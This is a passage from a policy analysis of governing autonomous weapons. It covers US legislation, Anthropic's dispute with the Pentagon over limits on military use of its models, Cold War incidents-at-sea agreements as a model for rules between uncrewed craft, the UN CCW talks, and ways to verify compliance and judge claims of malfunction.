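- The Pentagon keeps a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could be the most useful part for systems that act in milliseconds. A person can't follow such a decision as it happens, but an investigator can reconstruct it afterwards if the software saved the radar track, the settings and the condition that triggered the shot. Near misses matter because wrong shots are rare. If there were 50 near misses for each wrong shot, a navy could find a fault long before it killed anyone. Crews would have to report near misses honestly, but they are less likely to if each report can end a career.

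The requirement for manual control is harder to apply. A ship can carry a switch that returns its gun to manual, but the crew can't use the gun by hand against a missile two seconds away. A court that read the requirement strictly might find that the vehicle and ship defences that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review don't meet it. A final law should state whether the ability to switch a system off between attacks is enough.

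The committee's draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure these weapons work, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The full text, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on oversight of the rules of engagement.

Senator Adam Schiff proposed a stricter approach in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. His bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. Under the bill, an uncrewed weapon that lost contact could not choose new targets. This is close to the rule the Pentagon dropped in 2023, and it would settle the case of a drone group whose link an enemy jams. A weakness of the accountability rule is that it designates the highest-ranking officer with command over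 the weapon, who might be a general a thousand miles away. It would be better to question the captain who chose the settings and hold the general accountable for the limits on those settings.

In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final act. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would let the Pentagon set up regional hubs for testing weapons, which could make realistic trials easier to arrange.

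Negotiators published the compromise bill on 8 December. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) describes the bill's budget and its lack of limits on the Iran war. The bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on regional test hubs, standards for autonomous counter-drone weapons and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. It is not yet clear whether the Senate's general framework survived, so its rules on supervision, fail-safes and records should still count as proposals.

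### Whether a supplier may set limits

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to add its own limits by seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

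The Pentagon's case rests partly on democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a general, but neither can easily hold a software company to account for a lost battle. The law already limits what the military may do, and officials see no reason for a company to add more limits. The government also argued that Anthropic could influence its models after delivery. A commander can't safely depend on a system that its maker might change or withdraw during an operation.

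Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. In the company's favour, a developer often knows a model's faults better than its customers do, and a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else without penalising the supplier.

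Courts have ruled differently on the two designations, which rest on different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

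NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

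The effect of a supplier's limit depends on how the supplier enforces it. A remote switch would let a company stop a system during a battle, and the Pentagon is right to refuse it. A contract clause gives the company much less control, because the software keeps working and the company can only complain or sue. A model that Anthropic had trained to refuse certain tasks would fall in between. It would block some uses, but the military could test for refusals before buying, and Anthropic could not add new ones later without approval. The memorandum's wording doesn't clearly settle that case.

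US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already gives suppliers some indirect influence, because it requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification. A commander who used a model to choose targets when its developer had never tested it for that purpose would struggle to comply. The authority to forbid the use still belongs to the department. This division seems right for technical limits, provided the department listens when a supplier reports that a system is unreliable.

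Limits based on values rather than reliability are better set by Congress than by either side of a contract. The Senate's June draft would have addressed both of Anthropic's concerns by barring the military from using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and from using it to track or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). But the first ban uses an undefined phrase from the directive, so the Pentagon would still largely decide what the ban means unless Congress defines the phrase.

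## Rules and agreements between rival states

Congress and the Pentagon can decide how American systems behave, but the result of an encounter also depends on the other side's secret rules. Two machines can start a fight even though both apply their rules correctly, as the earlier example of a fire-control radar showed. Suppose navy A's uncrewed boats point such a radar at unfamiliar vessels but ignore it when others do the same, while navy B's boats never point it but fire at any vessel that does. Each navy could run many exercises among its own boats without a shot being fired, but B's boats would fire at A's when they met.

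Neither navy could find this fault by testing only its own program. They could fix it without exchanging programs if A stopped pointing the radar or B stopped treating that as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits of this kind for crewed ships in 1972.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely shadowed and crowded each other. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The navies themselves then negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement.

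The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids commanders to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or to shine a searchlight on its bridge. Aircrews may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. A ship that follows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and ships must not hinder a formation's manoeuvres. Crews use agreed flag, light and radio signals to announce what they are about to do. Each side gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. A protocol added in 1973 forbids simulated attacks on the other side's merchant ships.

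Officers from both navies met every year to review each incident, and naval attachés handled complaints in between. The meetings got little publicity, which made it easier for an officer to admit that a captain had behaved badly. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail, and there were no inspectors.

According to published American counts, serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The Soviet navy was at sea much more by then, and if encounters doubled, the rate per encounter fell by about 80%. This is decent evidence that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked, but not proof. Relations between the two governments had also improved by 1972, captains may have learned from the earlier collisions, and there was no similar pair of navies without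 an agreement for comparison.

The agreement did little to prevent collisions that a government intended. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

### The 1989 agreement and the hotlines

The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed in 1989, extended the idea to forces on land and in the air. It covered four activities: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side's forces in agreed "special caution areas", and interfering with its command networks. It gave troops common radio frequencies and phrases for contacting each other on the spot. Both sides promised to end any such incident without force.

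The clause on command networks is the closest precedent for a rule about automatic jammers. It applied only to interference that could harm people or equipment, so two jammers that only blinded each other's radars might not have violated it. Losing radar coverage can still be dangerous in a crisis, as the earlier example showed.

Washington and Moscow opened their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text rather than speech, to give leaders time to think and reduce translation mistakes. A 1971 agreement requires each side to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

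China is not a party to any of these agreements. It has a defence telephone link with the United States, and in 2014 the two countries adopted voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The telephone link only works if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the defence chiefs.

### An incidents agreement for machines

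*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 one. It would create a forum where states share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. The proposal is only an outline. The older agreements suggest what its working rules might be:

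| Rule | Cold War model | What is harder with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft identify themselves by a light and a coded radio broadcast | Agreed signals between ships | A rival can't tell whether software or a distant operator is steering |
| Craft keep a fixed distance apart | Ships "remain well clear" | Software needs a number |
| States announce tests in advance | Notice of dangerous exercises | The notice tells a rival where to watch |
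| Operators report a malfunction at once | The 1971 duty to report nuclear accidents | The report has to reach a watch officer within a minute or two |

The minimum distance between vessels may be the hardest term to negotiate. In the 1970s the US and Soviet navies discussed fixed distances but could not agree on any, so they left captains to judge what "well clear" meant. The programmer of an autonomous boat has to set a specific figure. If state A sets 500 metres and state B sets 2,000, A's boat will repeatedly break B's rule without detecting a violation.

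### Two uncrewed vessels meet

Suppose boat A is travelling at 30 knots when a navigation fault turns it straight towards boat B, which is coming the other way at 20 knots. They close at 50 knots, or 25.7 metres per second. B's software treats any boat that comes within 500 metres at speed as an explosive boat and fires. A's operators, on a ship over the horizon, need two minutes to notice the fault and another minute to stop the engine. Time is measured from when B detects A at 4,000 metres.

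| Distance | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | B detects an unknown boat | B receives a broadcast that marks A as uncrewed |
| 2,000 m (78 seconds) | B points its fire-control radar at A, and A's software responds by jamming | A has broken the distance rule, so B turns away and calls A's operators without using that radar |
| 500 m | B fires at 136 seconds | B would fire at 370 seconds, but A's engine has already stopped |

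Turning away makes most of the difference. Once B is running from A at 20 knots, A gains on it at only 10 knots, or 5.1 metres per second. The last 1,500 metres before B may fire then take

1,500 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 292 seconds

instead of 58. A's operators stop the engine after 180 seconds, when the boats are still about 1.5 km apart. (This ignores the few seconds B needs to turn.) The rule also removes the radar lock and the jamming, so neither side has anything to answer.

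B hasn't had to trust anybody, because it could still fire at 500 metres if A were an attack, whatever A had broadcast. However, a rival could keep sending boats it claimed were faulty to chase B out of its patrol area. One such boat would be treated as an accident, but six in a month would be raised at the yearly review, and B's government could suspend the rule if the rival's explanations were poor.

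The same rule would not help against a fast missile, which would cover those 2,000 metres in a couple of seconds. An incidents agreement is useful for slow craft that meet often, and for the minutes before anyone launches a fast weapon.

### The UN talks after the November conference

Most public diplomacy on autonomous weapons has been about how much human control the law should require, rather than rules of engagement for systems that act in milliseconds. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

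The fullest public list of proposed limits is in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests how states should provide it:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system may undertake by itself
- keep the system from significantly changing its own mission without a person
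- make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it disables itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

These resemble the limits on shots, area and duration that a commander might set for a ship, but the draft uses "should" for them and contains no numbers.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) went further and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also called for restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, a restriction that earlier drafts had included. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

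On 4 September 2026, experts at the UN talks on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus, after American and Russian diplomats had spent the last 15 hours revising it. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which relays The Washington Post's anonymous sources, reports that the diplomats removed the requirement that the weapons be "predictable and reliable", along with provisions on ethics and on human review of targets chosen by AI. Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

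The report's agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A ship's gun in automatic mode would probably qualify, since it can kill an aircrew. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the description may also cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third machine fires. The components that make up the weapon could then change from one shot to the next, which would seem to make it hard to review in advance.

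The November review conference was supposed to decide whether to turn this text into a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty advocate's viewpoint. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

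The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Any one of the 128 states can block it then too. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. That description is generous, but the mandate does go further than the earlier one, which covered only elements of an instrument.

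### Where the main powers differ

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium pressed hardest for a binding protocol. JURIST cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that support negotiating one or are open to it. Supporters' main argument is that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms and, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not support a ban. An American paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and so spare civilians. Diplomats interviewed by the Guardian said the two countries wanted a similar result in November but behaved differently. In Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's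 report, the diplomats accuse Russia of filibustering and say the American delegates looked for wording everybody could accept.

The same summary lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. This may commit China to less than it seems, because in earlier UN papers it proposed banning only weapons that nobody can stop once started and that meet several other conditions. Almost any weapon with an off switch would remain legal under that definition. The American delegation reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, two years after the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, but it did not announce an agreement.

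European states' positions are unclear. The summary lists France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but both had joined a call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

States that support a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might gradually make some weapons less acceptable, but Russia and the United States would be free to stay out.

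Even a binding treaty based on the December draft would not have stopped boat B from firing. Boats A and B could both have complied, each with a lawful target list, a time limit, a patrol area and a cap on shots, though the cap would at least have kept the exchange short. Under the draft, each state sets its own limits and doesn't have to disclose them to a rival. An incidents agreement deals with the encounter itself, and only the two rival states have to sign it, rather than 128.

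### Voluntary declarations

The United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. As of November 2024, the date of the count given in a March 2026 Congressional Research Service update, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

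A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support among the largest powers. The United States and China both backed the statement at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States backed the one in Seoul the next year. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of voluntary principles, but neither the United States nor China did. The American decision not to endorse them weakens the country's case for voluntary norms over a treaty.

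### What a rival can check

The standard objection to any agreement on autonomy is that nobody can verify it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) support a ban but accept most of this objection in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They write that if a weapon can already find and track targets and needs only an operator's "go", a software switch could make it fully autonomous. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that the code contains no such option, and say no military would let inspectors look closely enough to try. They expect large-scale testing to be harder to hide.

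One proposed alternative is to check afterwards whether a person ordered a particular shot. When an operator gives the order, the console saves what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands and the command itself. A sealed device computes a short code, called a *hash*, from this record and stores it with the time. If anybody changed even one bit of the record, it would no longer match the hash. A second device on the weapon logs when the weapon fired. Inspectors collect only the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about tactics, and the state keeps the records. If another state later complains, the accused state can produce the record, and inspectors can check it against the hash. They can also compare the time of the order with the time of the shot. If the weapon fired at 14:37:02 and the order was given at 14:37:05, the weapon fired by itself.

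This scheme is clever, but it proves only that somebody pressed a button, so an operator who approves every proposal without looking would pass. It also requires states to put sealed devices on all their remotely operated weapons and let inspectors visit them. Governments that would not accept the word "negotiate" are unlikely to agree to that soon. The ban would exclude most of the fastest defences, because Gubrud and Altmann would exempt supervised systems that protect people from incoming projectiles, provided the system leaves the decision to a person for as long as it safely can.

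Rules about visible behaviour avoid most of this. B can measure its distance from A with its own radar, detect whether A has locked on to it, and record both for the yearly meeting. It doesn't need to know why A came too close. Gubrud and Altmann note that most armed uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so a rival can usually recognise them from outside. But the rival can't see whether a boat is autonomous at that moment, and a state could easily lie about that. The rules should therefore apply to all uncrewed craft, whether or not software is in control.

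Past behaviour is a less reliable guide under such rules than it was under the 1972 agreement. A captain who had behaved well for ten years would probably do so tomorrow, but a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, and a good record is then little evidence of how the new version will act. States could agree to announce major updates, but a rival would have to take the announcement on trust. The rules are nearly useless in computer networks, where the victim often can't tell who did what. Jamming falls in between, because a receiver can usually locate a strong jammer but can't tell whether a person switched it on.

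### Would a state believe that it was a malfunction?

At least one real test came on 9 March 2022, when an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew 124 km into Pakistan in under four minutes and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later, India said a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan called the explanation simplistic and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures, so its first explanation was incomplete at best.

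Pakistan did not retaliate, but its restraint had more to do with the circumstances than with India's explanation. India had fired a single missile with no warhead, there was no crisis at the time, and Pakistan had two days to think before India said anything publicly. Restraint would be much harder if a swarm sank a patrol boat during a blockade.

A bare claim of malfunction is weak evidence because an attacker would make it too. Suppose B's government thinks an attack and a malfunction equally likely. An honest government would report a malfunction every time, and an attacker would pretend there had been one nine times in ten. Hearing the claim lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 47%. An action that would spoil an attack is far more persuasive. If A switched off all its similar boats in the area, which an honest government might do 80% of the time and an attacker only 10%,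 the probability would fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

The figures are invented, but they suggest that A's officers should report the malfunction before the boat arrives if they can, say where the other boats are, and stop them where B can watch. Advance notice of a test in the same area would also help, provided it reaches the officers at the screens. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators.

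Gubrud and Altmann designed their sealed record for a ban, but it might also be more useful here. If A's boat had stored a hash of its sensor data and settings during operation, A could later release the data and settings to show that it had not invented the fault afterwards. A determined attacker could still have planted the fault beforehand. The record would also have to come out within hours to calm a crisis, and few navies would readily give a rival a file that shows what makes their weapons fire.
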